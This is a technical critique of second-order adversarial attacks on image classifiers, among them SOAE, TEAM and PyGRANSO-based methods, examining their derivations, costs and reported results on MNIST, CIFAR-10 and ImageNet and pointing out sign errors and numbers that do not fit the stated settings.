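The attack of Li and colleagues uses a method from virtual adversarial training, which trains a network to keep its confidences steady when the input changes slightly. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced this training in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). It looks for the small perturbation that changes the confidences the most, and it doesn't need the correct label.

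Let $D(r)$ be the change in the confidences caused by a perturbation $r$, measured with a divergence. As in the one-step spectral attack, the gradient of $D$ is exactly zero at $r = 0$, and the best small perturbation lies along the top eigenvector of its Hessian. Power iteration starts with a random unit vector $d$ and repeatedly replaces it with $Hd/\|Hd\|_2$. Since one of the two gradients in the finite difference is zero, each product takes only one gradient evaluation:

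$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi} .$$

According to Miyato and colleagues, approximating the gradient that training needs takes at most two forward and backward passes.

Li and colleagues applied the same method to the cross-entropy loss. They argued that adversarial training flattens the loss around natural images, so that $\nabla L(x)$ nearly vanishes and only the curvature term is left:

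$$L(x+r) - L(x) \approx \tfrac12\, r^\top H\, r .$$

For a fixed $\ell_2$ length, the best $r$ is again along the top eigenvector, provided its eigenvalue is positive. With one round of power iteration and $\nabla L(x)$ set to zero, the direction becomes

$$r_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{\nabla L(x+\xi d)}{\|\nabla L(x+\xi d)\|_2} .$$

This is a normalised gradient, computed at a randomly shifted image. How close it comes to an eigenvector depends on how nearly the original gradient vanishes, because in general

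$$\nabla L(x+\xi d) \approx g + \xi Hd .$$

As $\xi$ shrinks, the direction goes back to that of $g$ unless $g$ is exactly zero.

The curvature term is also small because $d$ is random. In 784 dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along any particular direction is typically about 1/28. For ordinarily trained LeNet-5 networks on MNIST, Yao and colleagues report a top input-Hessian eigenvalue of about 0.5 on test images and a gradient length of about 0.1. If one eigenvalue dominates, $Hd$ is about 0.018 long. Even with $\xi = 1$, the curvature term would turn the direction only about 10° away from the gradient. The turn would be larger on an adversarially trained network if its gradient had shrunk more than its curvature.

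Li and colleagues also argue that, because adversarial training solves a saddle-point problem, the gradient should be zero at the worst-case input. This doesn't support the attack, because a worst case strictly inside the budget is a local maximum, where no direction curves upward and a step along the top eigenvector can't increase the loss. If the worst case lies on the edge of the budget, the gradient need not be zero, since it can still point outwards. The argument for using curvature therefore depends on the loss being flat at the natural image. Li and colleagues have some evidence that attacks encounter small gradients. During PGD attacks on MNIST, the average gradient was much shorter on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, than on an ordinary one. But PGD uses only the gradient's direction, so a short gradient is a problem only if it rounds to zero or points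 the wrong way, or if curvature outweighs it over the length of the budget.

### Averaging over Gaussian noise

A single random $d$ gives a noisy direction, so the final version of the attack averages many gradients:

$$\bar g = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla L(x+d)\big], \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\frac{\bar g}{\|\bar g\|_2}\Big).$$

The average, which Li and colleagues present as a way to reduce variance, also removes the $Hd$ term that was meant to reveal the eigenvector. The noise is as likely to be $-d$ as $d$, so these terms cancel. In the two-pixel example with $g = (1,\,0.2)$ and $H = \mathrm{diag}(1,\,10)$, shifting the image by $(0.1,\,0.1)$ gives a gradient of $(1.1,\,1.2)$, and shifting it by $(-0.1,\,-0.1)$ gives $(0.9,\,-0.8)$. Their average is $(1,\,0.2)$, the original gradient. On any quadratic loss, the full average over the noise is exactly $g$.

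Swapping the gradient and the average shows what the attack does instead:

$$\bar g = \nabla L_\sigma(x), \qquad L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(x+d)\big].$$

The attack is therefore PGD on a smoothed loss $L_\sigma$. For a smooth network and small $\sigma$,

$$\bar g \approx g + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Curvature affects the direction only through its rate of change, a third derivative. In practice the attacker averages a finite number of gradients, so some of the random $Hd$ term survives, but it shrinks as the number of samples grows.

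Smoothing can still help where exact derivatives fail. For example, suppose a one-dimensional loss is flat up to $t = 0.1$ and then rises with a slope of 1. At $t = 0$ both the gradient and the Hessian are zero, so neither PGD nor exact power iteration has a direction to follow. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 16% of the noisy points land on the rising part, and the average slope is 0.16 in the right direction. This fits Li and colleagues' intuition that the noise helps the method move out of local maxima. It also means that the attack could succeed on a network with gradient masking without using any curvature, so its successes against adversarially trained networks on MNIST are not clear evidence that second-order information helps. Each step requires one gradient per noise sample, whereas a PGD step requires only one gradient.

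### How SOAE works

SOAE, the Second-Order Adversarial Example attack, combines many Hessian-vector products instead of settling for one. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, chose the direction $H^{-1}g$, and approximated it within a Krylov subspace, the set of all combinations of $g, Hg, H^2g, \ldots, H^{m-1}g$. The repeated products soon become almost parallel to one another, as in power iteration, so the algorithm builds perpendicular vectors as it goes:

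1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current image and take $\delta_0 = g$ as the first guess.
2. Estimate $Hg$ from a finite difference with step $\eta$. The residual $r_0 = g - Hg$ measures how far the guess is from solving $H\delta = g$. Divide it by its length to get $v_1$.
3. Multiply the newest vector $v_j$ by $H$ with another finite difference. Subtract the result's components along all the earlier vectors, and normalise what remains to get $v_{j+1}$.
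4. Find the combination $\tilde\delta = \delta_0 + \sum_j \gamma_j v_j$ with the smallest residual $\|g - H\tilde\delta\|_2$. If this is less than $\tau$ times the initial residual, go on to step 5. Otherwise return to step 3.
5. Move the image by $(\alpha/N)\,\tilde\delta$, clip it back into the budget, and start again from step 1, for $N$ iterations in all.

Steps 2 to 4 are the generalised minimal residual method (GMRES), a standard solver for large linear systems. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*, justify using it by calling the Hessian nonsymmetric. But a Hessian is symmetric wherever the second derivatives are continuous. Finite-difference errors can make the computed Hessian slightly asymmetric. For a symmetric matrix, the related solver MINRES finds the same solution while storing only the last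 few vectors.

GMRES has to store every vector $v_j$, so Qian and colleagues are wrong to claim that SOAE needs no extra storage. On ImageNet, their stricter recommended threshold needs 1,324 vectors, or about 800 megabytes per image at 32-bit precision.

### Is H⁻¹g a good direction?

Qian and colleagues derive their direction by setting the derivative of the quadratic model to zero, which gives $g + H\delta = 0$. The stationary point is therefore $-H^{-1}g$, but both versions of the paper omit the minus sign. The omission helps the attack when $H$ is positive definite, because the stationary point is the model's minimum and $+H^{-1}g$ leads away from it. When $H$ is negative definite, the stationary point is the maximum, so moving along $+H^{-1}g$ decreases the quadratic model's value.

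Even in the favourable case, $H^{-1}g$ has the same weakness as the Newton direction that Yao and colleagues used: it shrinks the most strongly curved components. In the two-pixel example with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, it does worse than the gradient and much worse than the top eigenvector:

| Direction | Rise in the quadratic model |
|---|---|
| $H^{-1}g$ | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.68 |
| Top eigenvector of $H$ | 1.35 |
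| Exact maximum | 1.40 |

Qian and colleagues call the gradient a strong first guess because earlier work found it well aligned with the direction of greatest curvature. If the two were perfectly aligned, $H^{-1}g$ would be a multiple of $g$, so the Hessian-vector products would not change the direction.

On a ReLU network, the effect of $H^{-1}g$ has a simple description. As before, let $a_i$ be the gradient of wrong class $i$'s logit minus that of the correct class. The Hessian has no ordinary inverse there, since its rank is at most one less than the number of classes, but $H\delta = g$ still has solutions. Try a $\delta$ that raises every wrong class by the same amount $c$ relative to the correct class, so that $a_i^\top\delta = c$ for all $i$. Then

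$$H\delta = \sum_{i\neq y} s_i\,a_i\,(a_i^\top\delta) - g\,(g^\top\delta) = c\,g - c\,(1-s_y)\,g = c\,s_y\,g ,$$

which equals $g$ when $c = 1/s_y$. If the $a_i$ are linearly independent, the shortest solution has this property. It pushes all the wrong classes up equally, so its direction does not depend on which of them is closest to winning.

In the earlier three-class example, with $a_2 = (2,\,0)$ and $a_3 = (0,\,6)$, this direction is $(3,\,1)$. It mostly changes the first pixel, although the second pixel has three times as much effect on its class as the first has on its own. When the wrong classes have confidences of 0.3 and 0.1, the direction changes the label after a step of 0.365, compared with 0.422 for the gradient and 0.320 for the maximum of the quadratic model, but it raises the loss less than the gradient does. When both wrong classes have a confidence of 0.2, it needs a step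 of 0.579, three times as long as the gradient's 0.193.

Qian and colleagues also bound how much worse their perturbation can be than the best possible one. For a budget of $\epsilon$ and a limit $M$ on the third derivatives, the gap is at most

$$2\epsilon\|g\|_q + 2\epsilon^2\|H\|_{p,q} + \tfrac{\epsilon^3M}{3} .$$

This is not evidence of a strong attack, because the same bound holds for any perturbation within the budget, including a random one. The bound is much tighter for the perturbation that maximizes the quadratic model within the budget. No other allowed perturbation gives the model a higher value, so the first two terms disappear and the gap is at most $\epsilon^3M/3$. But $H^{-1}g$ is not that maximizer, so the tighter bound doesn't apply to SOAE.

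Instead of solving $H\delta = g$, an attacker who has built the Krylov subspace could maximise the quadratic model within it by solving $(\lambda I - H)\,d = g$ for a suitable $\lambda$. This would take no more gradients and probably fewer, because Krylov methods tend to find the most strongly curved directions first, while solving $H\delta = g$ accurately also requires resolving the nearly flat ones. SOAE did lower accuracy further than PGD on the PGD-trained networks that Qian and colleagues tested, but the formula for its direction does not explain why.

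### What an iteration of SOAE costs

Qian and colleagues report that SOAE needs fewer than four iterations to do about as well as PGD with 7 or 20. But the iterations are not comparable. A PGD step takes one gradient, while an SOAE iteration takes $m + 2$: one for $g$, one for $Hg$ and one for each of the $m$ dimensions of the Krylov subspace. The threshold $\tau$ determines $m$:

| Dataset | $\tau = 10^{-1}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
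|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 | 26 | 43 | 71 | 152 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22 | 38 | 65 | 117 | 243 |
| ImageNet | 221 | 327 | 746 | 1,324 | 2,196 |

Qian and colleagues recommend a $\tau$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, since looser thresholds weakened the attack and stricter ones only slowed it. On CIFAR-10, the recommended thresholds give 65 to 117 dimensions and require 67 to 119 gradients per iteration. Three iterations take 201 to 357 gradients, 10 to 18 times as many as 20-step PGD. Even the loosest threshold in their table requires more than the 15 dimensions they elsewhere describe as enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

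The 2024 version acknowledges that the number of iterations doesn't fully measure computation, but says a single SOAE iteration takes only "a little longer" than a first-order one. It attributes the difference to linear combinations and small matrix multiplications, though the extra gradients should add far more time. The paper also reports that attacking all of CIFAR-10 took only an hour longer than AutoAttack on one graphics card. Because AutoAttack runs four attacks, it is a demanding comparison for strength but a lenient one for speed.

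Qian and colleagues needed 22 dimensions even at the loosest threshold, which is suspiciously many for a ResNet18, since that network normally has ReLU units. On a ten-class ReLU network, the Hessian has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues inside a linear piece, and GMRES with exact products would finish in at most nine rounds. Errors in the finite differences could explain the higher number, since they can make a low-rank matrix look like one of much higher rank. Yao and colleagues had a related difficulty when they computed a Newton direction with conjugate gradients, and suggested that numerical problems caused by the low rank had weakened their attack on CIFAR-10.

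SOAE's step size makes such errors likely. Qian and colleagues found that the attack worked best with $\eta$ below $10^{-5}$ and was much weaker above $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-2}$, most of its outputs on MNIST no longer fooled the network. The first difference moves the image by $\eta g$, not by $\eta$ times a unit vector. If $g$ has a length of 0.1, as on the ordinary LeNet-5 networks above, an $\eta$ of $10^{-5}$ changes a typical pixel by about $4\times10^{-8}$. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so rounding would erase or distort the change in many bright pixels. Larger steps should have reduced this rounding error, and it's unclear why they made the attack worse. One possible reason is that they cross more kinks.

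### Quasi-Newton methods

Quasi-Newton methods estimate curvature from the gradients they already compute, so they need no extra gradients for Hessian-vector products. BFGS stores a full approximate Hessian, whereas L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used in the first adversarial attack, keeps only the most recent steps and gradient changes. When a step crosses a kink, both methods treat the jump in the gradient as strong curvature, much as a finite difference over a long step does.

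Lee and Chandrakasan tested whether a little curvature information could give PGD a better starting point. They chose a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with steadily increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because PGD needed unusually many steps to attack this network. One version of the attack started along an approximate top eigenvector, found with one round of power iteration. Unlike Li and colleagues, they subtracted the gradient at the original image instead of assuming it was zero. Another version started along a Newton direction from a single BFGS update. Each start took two extra gradients, which left three for ordinary PGD steps when the total was five.

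With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, plain PGD left 7.11% accuracy after five gradients, the eigenvector start 4.82% and the BFGS start 3.60%. This is a useful saving, and the comparison counts gradients fairly. But plain PGD brought accuracy below 0.1% with 100 steps, so on this network curvature helped PGD find adversarial examples sooner but added few that it would have missed. The Newton direction's advantage over the eigenvector may seem odd given the two-pixel example. One possible reason is that an eigenvector has no preferred sign, so a random start can send the attack against the gradient.

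A more ambitious approach is to use a general-purpose solver for the whole problem. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) used PyGRANSO, which handles constrained problems whose functions may have kinks. PyGRANSO combines BFGS with sequential quadratic programming. It chooses each direction by solving a small problem with a quadratic objective and linearised constraints, then sets the step length with a line search. It approximates the Hessian of a penalty function that combines the loss with constraint violations, so some of the curvature it estimates is unrelated to the network.

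PyGRANSO was slow on attacks until Liang and colleagues reformulated the problem. Requiring every pixel to stay between 0 and 1 creates thousands of constraints, so they combined these into one by requiring the $\ell_2$ norm of all the violations to be zero. The derivative of the $\ell_\infty$ norm involves only the pixel that has changed the most, so the solver could correct only a few pixels at a time. They replaced this norm with separate limits on each pixel and combined those too. They also capped the loss, because the solver was slow to return to the perturbation budget when it could keep raising the loss indefinitely.

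Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, compared the improved method with Auto-PGD on networks trained to resist attack. They ran both on the cross-entropy loss and on the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Dataset and budget | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin | PyGRANSO, cross-entropy | PyGRANSO, margin | All four combined |
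|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 81.81% | 81.06% | 81.99% | 81.02% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.03 | 69.44% | 67.71% | 88.71% | 68.20% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 4.7 | 42.44% | 44.06% | 42.50% | 43.52% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ 0.016 | 46.78% | 47.54% | 73.92% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

With the margin loss, the two solvers are within 0.6 points of each other in every row. Both use only gradients, so the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues about first-order adversaries applies to them and predicts such close results. Liang and colleagues attribute PyGRANSO's failures with cross-entropy under $\ell_\infty$ budgets to poor scaling, in which the gradient of that loss grows as the attack succeeds and can overwhelm the constraints.

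The formulation affected the results more than the choice of solver did. On the same CIFAR-10 network with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, the 2022 version of PyGRANSO's attack left 73.6% accuracy with cross-entropy and 72.8% with the margin loss. In the 2023 version, accuracy under attack was 15 points higher with cross-entropy and almost 5 points lower with the margin loss.

PyGRANSO was about ten times slower than Auto-PGD, even though Auto-PGD had five restarts of 100 steps each. But PyGRANSO can stop when a solution is close to stationary and within the perturbation budget, instead of after a preset number of steps. Liang and colleagues found that Auto-PGD often reached its best loss only after AutoAttack's default step limit.

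PyGRANSO did relatively better as a minimum-norm attack. It was compared with FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack from AutoAttack, which repeatedly linearises the decision boundary as DeepFool does. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, the average $\ell_2$ perturbation was 1.00 for PyGRANSO and 1.02 for FAB. This small gain could easily be chance, because the difference varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The gain was clearer under the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, with averages of 12.02 for PyGRANSO and 13.92 for FAB. Under $\ell_\infty$ the averages were equal. PyGRANSO was also faster on average in most of these tests.

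PyGRANSO's advantage is clearest with distances for which PGD has no simple projection, such as a perceptual distance, which compares two images by the activations they produce inside another network. Against an ImageNet-100 network with a perceptual budget of 0.5, PyGRANSO with the margin loss succeeded on every image. A penalty-based attack designed for this distance succeeded on 97.0%, and a version of PGD adapted to it succeeded on 38.5%. These gaps are probably due more to how each method handles the constraint than to the quality of its Hessian approximation.

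## Success rates and perturbation sizes on ordinarily trained networks

Qian and colleagues compared their second-order attacks with first-order ones on undefended networks in the January and July 2020 versions of TEAM and in the 2021 journal paper. In the untargeted tests, the second-order attack fooled the network on every image, and its perturbations were nearly always the smallest. But the results are weak evidence that curvature helps, because the attacks had different budgets and goals, and many of the published numbers don't fit the stated settings.

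### The three sets of experiments

Each time, Qian and colleagues picked random test images that the network classified correctly and attacked them.

| | January 2020 | July 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | three-layer convolutional, 99.2% accuracy | two convolutional layers and 200 sigmoid units, 99.3% | LeNet, 98.79% |
| CIFAR-10 network | four-layer convolutional, 95.3% | two convolutional layers and 256 sigmoid units, 82% | AlexNet, 76.97% |
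| Images | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| FGSM budget | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| PGD budget | 8/255 | not tested | 0.3 |

The two 2020 versions give the following results for untargeted attacks. Each cell shows the mean $\ell_2$ size of the successful perturbations and the attack success rate. M-DI²-FGSM adds momentum and random resizing to iterated FGSM, mainly so that its examples also fool other networks.

| Attack | MNIST, January | CIFAR-10, January | MNIST, July | CIFAR-10, July |
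|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAM on the logit | 0.91, 100% | 0.29, 100% | 0.91, 100% | 0.29, 100% |
| TEAM on the confidence | 1.40, 100% | 0.30, 100% | 1.40, 100% | 0.30, 100% |
| DeepFool | 1.66, 88.12% | 0.16, 81.44% | 2.21, 100% | 0.90, 99.6% |
| PGD | 5.17, 100% | 1.63, 86.49% | – | – |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 3.14, 56.6% | 1.85, 48.1% | 3.14, 100% | 1.85, 99.4% |

In 2021, Qian and colleagues tested the later attack, which expands the loss instead of a class score, and also reported the largest change to any pixel value:

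| Attack | MNIST: ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Success | CIFAR-10: ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 1.97 | 0.24 | 100% | 1.84 | 0.24 | 100% |
| PGD | 2.25 | 0.26 | 100% | 2.18 | 0.58 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.56 | 0.27 | 100% | 2.42 | 0.30 | 100% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 2.75 | 0.29 | 95.1% | 3.12 | 0.25 | 91.7% |
| DeepFool | 3.25 | 0.30 | 88.1% | 2.92 | 0.30 | 81.4% |
| FGSM | 3.26 | 0.30 | 54.1% | 2.34 | 0.30 | 51.3% |

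In the January 2020 results, PGD's perturbations were more than five times as large as TEAM's on both datasets. In the 2021 results, the second-order perturbations were only 12% smaller than PGD's on MNIST and 16% smaller on CIFAR-10.

### Growing budgets against fixed ones

TEAM increases its perturbation budget until the label changes, so its 100% success rate is largely a result of its stopping rule. FGSM and PGD can fail because their budgets are fixed, and neither method is designed to keep the perturbation smaller than the budget allows.

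Suppose three images lie 0.5, 1 and 2 from the decision boundary, measured along the gradient. One attack lengthens its step along the gradient until the label changes, and succeeds on all three images with a mean perturbation size of 1.17. A second attack takes a fixed step of 1.5 in the same direction, and succeeds on two of the three with a mean size of 1.5. The first attack looks better on both success rate and perturbation size, although neither uses curvature.

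The choice of norm adds to the 2020 gap. PGD's usual $\ell_\infty$ version follows the sign of the gradient. To raise a linear model by the same amount, a sign step has to be longer than a gradient step by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}{\|g\|_1},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the factor is about 1.25. If only a tenth of the pixels matter, and those matter equally, it is about 3.2. An $\ell_2$ comparison therefore penalises a sign-based attack even on a perfectly flat surface. This doesn't explain the 2021 gap, because the second-order attack in that paper takes sign steps too.

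The choice of score also affects perturbation size. On MNIST, TEAM's perturbations were 54% larger when it attacked the confidence than when it attacked the logit, using second derivatives in both cases. This difference was larger than the one between the second-order attack and PGD in 2021. If one attack lowers a logit and the other raises the loss, comparing them can't separate the effect of curvature from the effect of the score.

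### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are fairer comparisons for TEAM because both search for small perturbations. In January 2020, DeepFool's mean perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.16, compared with 0.29 for TEAM. DeepFool's mean excludes the 18.56% of images on which it failed, which were probably harder to attack. Its overall mean would exceed TEAM's only if those images needed perturbations averaging more than 0.86.

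DeepFool's failures are odd because it normally continues until the label changes. One likely cause is that, in the January version, Qian and colleagues multiplied the gradient $w$ by $f/\|w\|_2$ instead of $f/\|w\|_2^2$, which makes each step $|f|$ long regardless of the gradient's length. If the score is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the boundary is an estimated 0.5 away, but the modified step has length 2. If the gradient is shorter than 1, the steps are too short, and DeepFool may run out of iterations. In July, they limited DeepFool to three iterations and didn't mention the modified formula.

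They compared TEAM with Carlini-Wagner on targeted attacks, choosing the easiest target class for each image, a random one or the hardest one. The mean $\ell_2$ sizes were:

| Dataset and target | TEAM, January | Carlini-Wagner, January | TEAM, July | Carlini-Wagner, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 1.70 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| MNIST, random | 1.84 | 2.21 | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| MNIST, hardest | 2.24 | 3.30 | 2.64 | 3.30 |
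| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the January figures, each attack had the smaller perturbations in three of the six rows, while in the July figures TEAM had the smaller perturbations in all six. The January figures for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 can't all be right, because they show the attack succeeding on every image but requiring a smaller perturbation for the hardest target than for a random one.

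In their July introduction, Qian and colleagues emphasise TEAM's higher success rate with random targets, where Carlini-Wagner reached 96.2% on MNIST and 99.2% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 difference is only two or three images out of 300. They report setting Carlini-Wagner's penalty weight to 1 and don't describe the tuning it normally needs, which may explain some of its failures.

The comparison with JSMA, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, reversed between January and July. With random targets on MNIST, JSMA changed an average of 199.6 pixels and TEAM 243.4 in the January results. In the July results, JSMA changed 76 and TEAM 56. It is also unclear how TEAM's method applies here, because the attack needs a derivative to solve for $\delta$ and the number of changed pixels has no useful one.

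Two of TEAM's targeted objectives, which maximise the target class's lead over its strongest rival in logits or in confidences, did much worse than the others. With random targets, they succeeded on only 70.1% to 78.5% of images. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the lead not being closely related to the target's confidence. But the network outputs the target class exactly when this lead is positive, so it should be a very good objective. A simpler explanation is a sign error. In the July version, the expanded formula adds the rival's score instead of subtracting it, and code following it would have raised the rival's score.

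### Numbers that don't fit the settings

In January, the stated budget let PGD change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. This limits the $\ell_2$ length of an MNIST perturbation to 0.031 × 28 = 0.88, but the table gives 5.17, which requires a budget of at least 0.18. PGD may have used the common MNIST setting of 0.3, in which case its large perturbations on MNIST reflect a large budget. The CIFAR-10 figure of 1.63 is just below its limit of 1.74, as expected from an attack that uses nearly its whole budget.

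PGD's success rate of 86.49% on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly low for a budget of 8/255, which is 3.1% of the full pixel range. Yao and colleagues found that iterated FGSM needed average $\ell_\infty$ changes of only 0.85% to 1.45% of the largest pixel value on four undefended CIFAR-10 networks. Some images needed much more than the average, so a few failures would be normal, but the low rate may also mean that PGD took too few steps or badly chosen ones. The January network's accuracy is also surprising, because a four-layer network with 95.3% accuracy would beat Yao and colleagues' Wide ResNet, which had 94.77%.

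The $\ell_\infty$ results are impossible as stated. TEAM's optimization problem keeps all pixels between 0 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than 1, but TEAM's mean $\ell_\infty$ sizes range from 1.32 to 3.2. A different pixel scale could explain values above 1, but not why TEAM's $\ell_\infty$ attack produced larger $\ell_\infty$ changes than its $\ell_2$ attack. For random targets on CIFAR-10 in July, the $\ell_2$ attack had a mean $\ell_2$ length of 0.70. A perturbation's largest single change can't exceed its $\ell_2$ length, so that attack's mean $\ell_\infty$ size was at most 0.70. The $\ell_\infty$ attack, which was supposed to keep this size small, averaged 2.10. FGSM's figures have a similar problem, since a single step with $\epsilon = 0.01$ can't produce the mean $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.36 reported for MNIST.

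The 2021 figures are also inconsistent with the attacks' settings. PGD's largest change on CIFAR-10 is 0.58, almost twice its budget of 0.3. FGSM should move nearly all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3, for an $\ell_2$ length of up to 16.6. The reported length is 2.34, which is equivalent to moving about 61 values by 0.3 and leaving the rest unchanged. Clipping can stop a pixel that is already black or white from moving further, but few photographs consist almost entirely of such pixels. FGSM's success rates are also low for a budget almost ten times the usual 8/255, although a larger FGSM step does not always work better.

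All the perturbations in the 2021 table are rather large. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ norm of 27.7, so the second-order attack's 1.84 is about 6.6% of a typical image's norm, and DeepFool's 2.92 is about 10.5%. On a small convolutional network with 85.78% accuracy, Yao and colleagues measured relative perturbations of 1.67% for DeepFool and 1.47% for Carlini-Wagner. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the networks and image scaling differ, but the gap suggests that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner produced much larger perturbations in 2021 than they needed to, and that a well-run first-order attack might have succeeded with a norm much smaller than 1.84.

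Qian and colleagues also give the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality in decibels that rises as the perturbation shrinks. For pixels between 0 and 1 it follows directly from the $\ell_2$ length:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

TEAM's mean perturbation length of 0.91 on MNIST corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 29.8 decibels, but the reported value is 73.03. Averaging over images can raise the mean PSNR above 29.8, but hardly by 43 decibels. Mistakenly using 255 as the peak value would add 48 decibels and give 77.9, which also doesn't match. The PSNR figures are therefore not independent evidence that TEAM's changes are harder to see.

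### Results that stayed the same

TEAM's untargeted results, including the PSNR values, are identical in the January and July 2020 versions, although the networks and the number of images changed. The July table very likely repeats the January results. The CIFAR-10 perturbation size of 0.29 also fits the January algorithm better, because that algorithm raised its budget in steps of 0.01. The July algorithm starts with a budget of 0.5, so its first perturbation should already have a length of 0.5 unless the quadratic model has its minimum inside the budget. For a logit on the July network, such a minimum would normally require all 256 sigmoid units to bend the logit upwards, which is very unlikely.

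Some figures changed between the two versions while others that depend on them did not. DeepFool's mean perturbation size on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.16 to 0.90, which should have lowered its PSNR by about 15 decibels, but the PSNR is 85.20 in both. M-DI²-FGSM went from fooling the network on about half of the images to nearly all of them, with exactly the same mean sizes. For the logit-lead objective with random MNIST targets, TEAM's mean size rose from 1.74 to 5.12, but its success rate stayed at 75.2%. That rate isn't possible with 300 images, since 225 successes make 75.0% and 226 make 75.3%.

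DeepFool's success rates of 88.1% and 81.4% in 2021 match the January 2020 rates after rounding, although both networks were new and the mean perturbation on CIFAR-10 had grown eighteenfold. Many of the other 2021 rates are impossible for 500 images; FGSM's 54.1%, for example, would be 270.5 images. Averaging over several samples could produce such a figure, but Qian and colleagues don't mention doing this.

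Mislabelled units, undocumented settings and rows kept from an earlier draft could explain most of these problems, and none of them proves that the second-order attacks were weak. But a reader can't tell which numbers belong to which network and budget, and the margins in 2021 are too small to be reliable given that uncertainty.

### Testing the 2021 proof with numbers

The 2021 paper also argues from theory that second-order perturbations are always smaller than PGD's. As explained earlier, its lower bound on the length has $L - \log 2$ under the square root where the constraint requires $\log 2 - L$. A numerical example shows how much this matters. Take a loss of $L = 0.1$, with a gradient length of 0.1 and a top Hessian eigenvalue of 0.5, about what Yao and colleagues measured on ordinary LeNet-5 networks. The correct bound is

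$$r \ge \frac{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 2(0.5)(0.593)} - 0.1}{0.5} \approx 1.35 .$$

With the sign used in the paper, the number under the square root is −0.583, so the bound isn't a real number. If the curvature is small enough for the root to be real, the bound is negative.

With the corrected sign, 1.35 is less than the length of 8.4 that the proof assumes for PGD on an MNIST image. But the conclusion that this always holds is false. For a flatter network, whose gradient length and top eigenvalue are both 0.01, the correct bound is 9.9, so no attack on the quadratic model can succeed with a length of 8.4, whether or not it uses the Hessian.

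The length of 8.4 is also unrealistic for PGD, whose successful perturbations averaged only 2.25 on MNIST in the same paper. A valid proof would have to compare the perturbations that the two algorithms actually produce.

The same kind of bound is more useful for describing the network. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) bounds the smallest successful $\ell_2$ perturbation from both sides under a quadratic model of the loss, and concludes that robustness falls as the gradient or the curvature grows. In the example, moving along the top eigenvector gives an upper bound if the sign is chosen so that the gradient term is not negative. The modeled loss then rises by at least $\tfrac12(0.5)r^2$, which reaches the required 0.593 at $r \approx 1.54$. The smallest successful perturbation under the quadratic model therefore has length between 1.35 and 1.54. A gradient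 attack that recomputes its direction may be as good at finding this perturbation as an attack that uses the Hessian.

### What a fair comparison would need

The most direct way to isolate the effect of curvature is to run TEAM twice, once with the Hessian and once with the Hessian set to zero, on the same network and images, with the same score, pixel limits and sequence of budgets. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the second version tries $-C\,g/\|g\|_2$ for each $C$. The difference between the smallest successful budgets on each image is then due to the quadratic term. None of the three papers includes this test. In the closest published experiment, Yao and colleagues used Swish networks with equal radius and iterations, and curvature lowered accuracy by less than two points after any number of iterations.

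That test would show whether curvature improves an attack that computes its derivatives only once. A second-order attack is worth using only if it also beats first-order attacks that recompute the gradient. For a fair comparison, both attacks can be run with the same limit $\epsilon$ on perturbation size, at several values of $\epsilon$, or both can search for the smallest successful perturbation.

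Cinà and colleagues took the second approach in AttackBench. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched over $\epsilon$, doubling the budget after a failure or halving it after a success until they had one budget that worked and one that didn't, then narrowing the gap by bisection. The search has ten rounds. Each attack is limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, including those used in the search. AttackBench also keeps the smallest successful perturbation found, because many implementations return only the last one.

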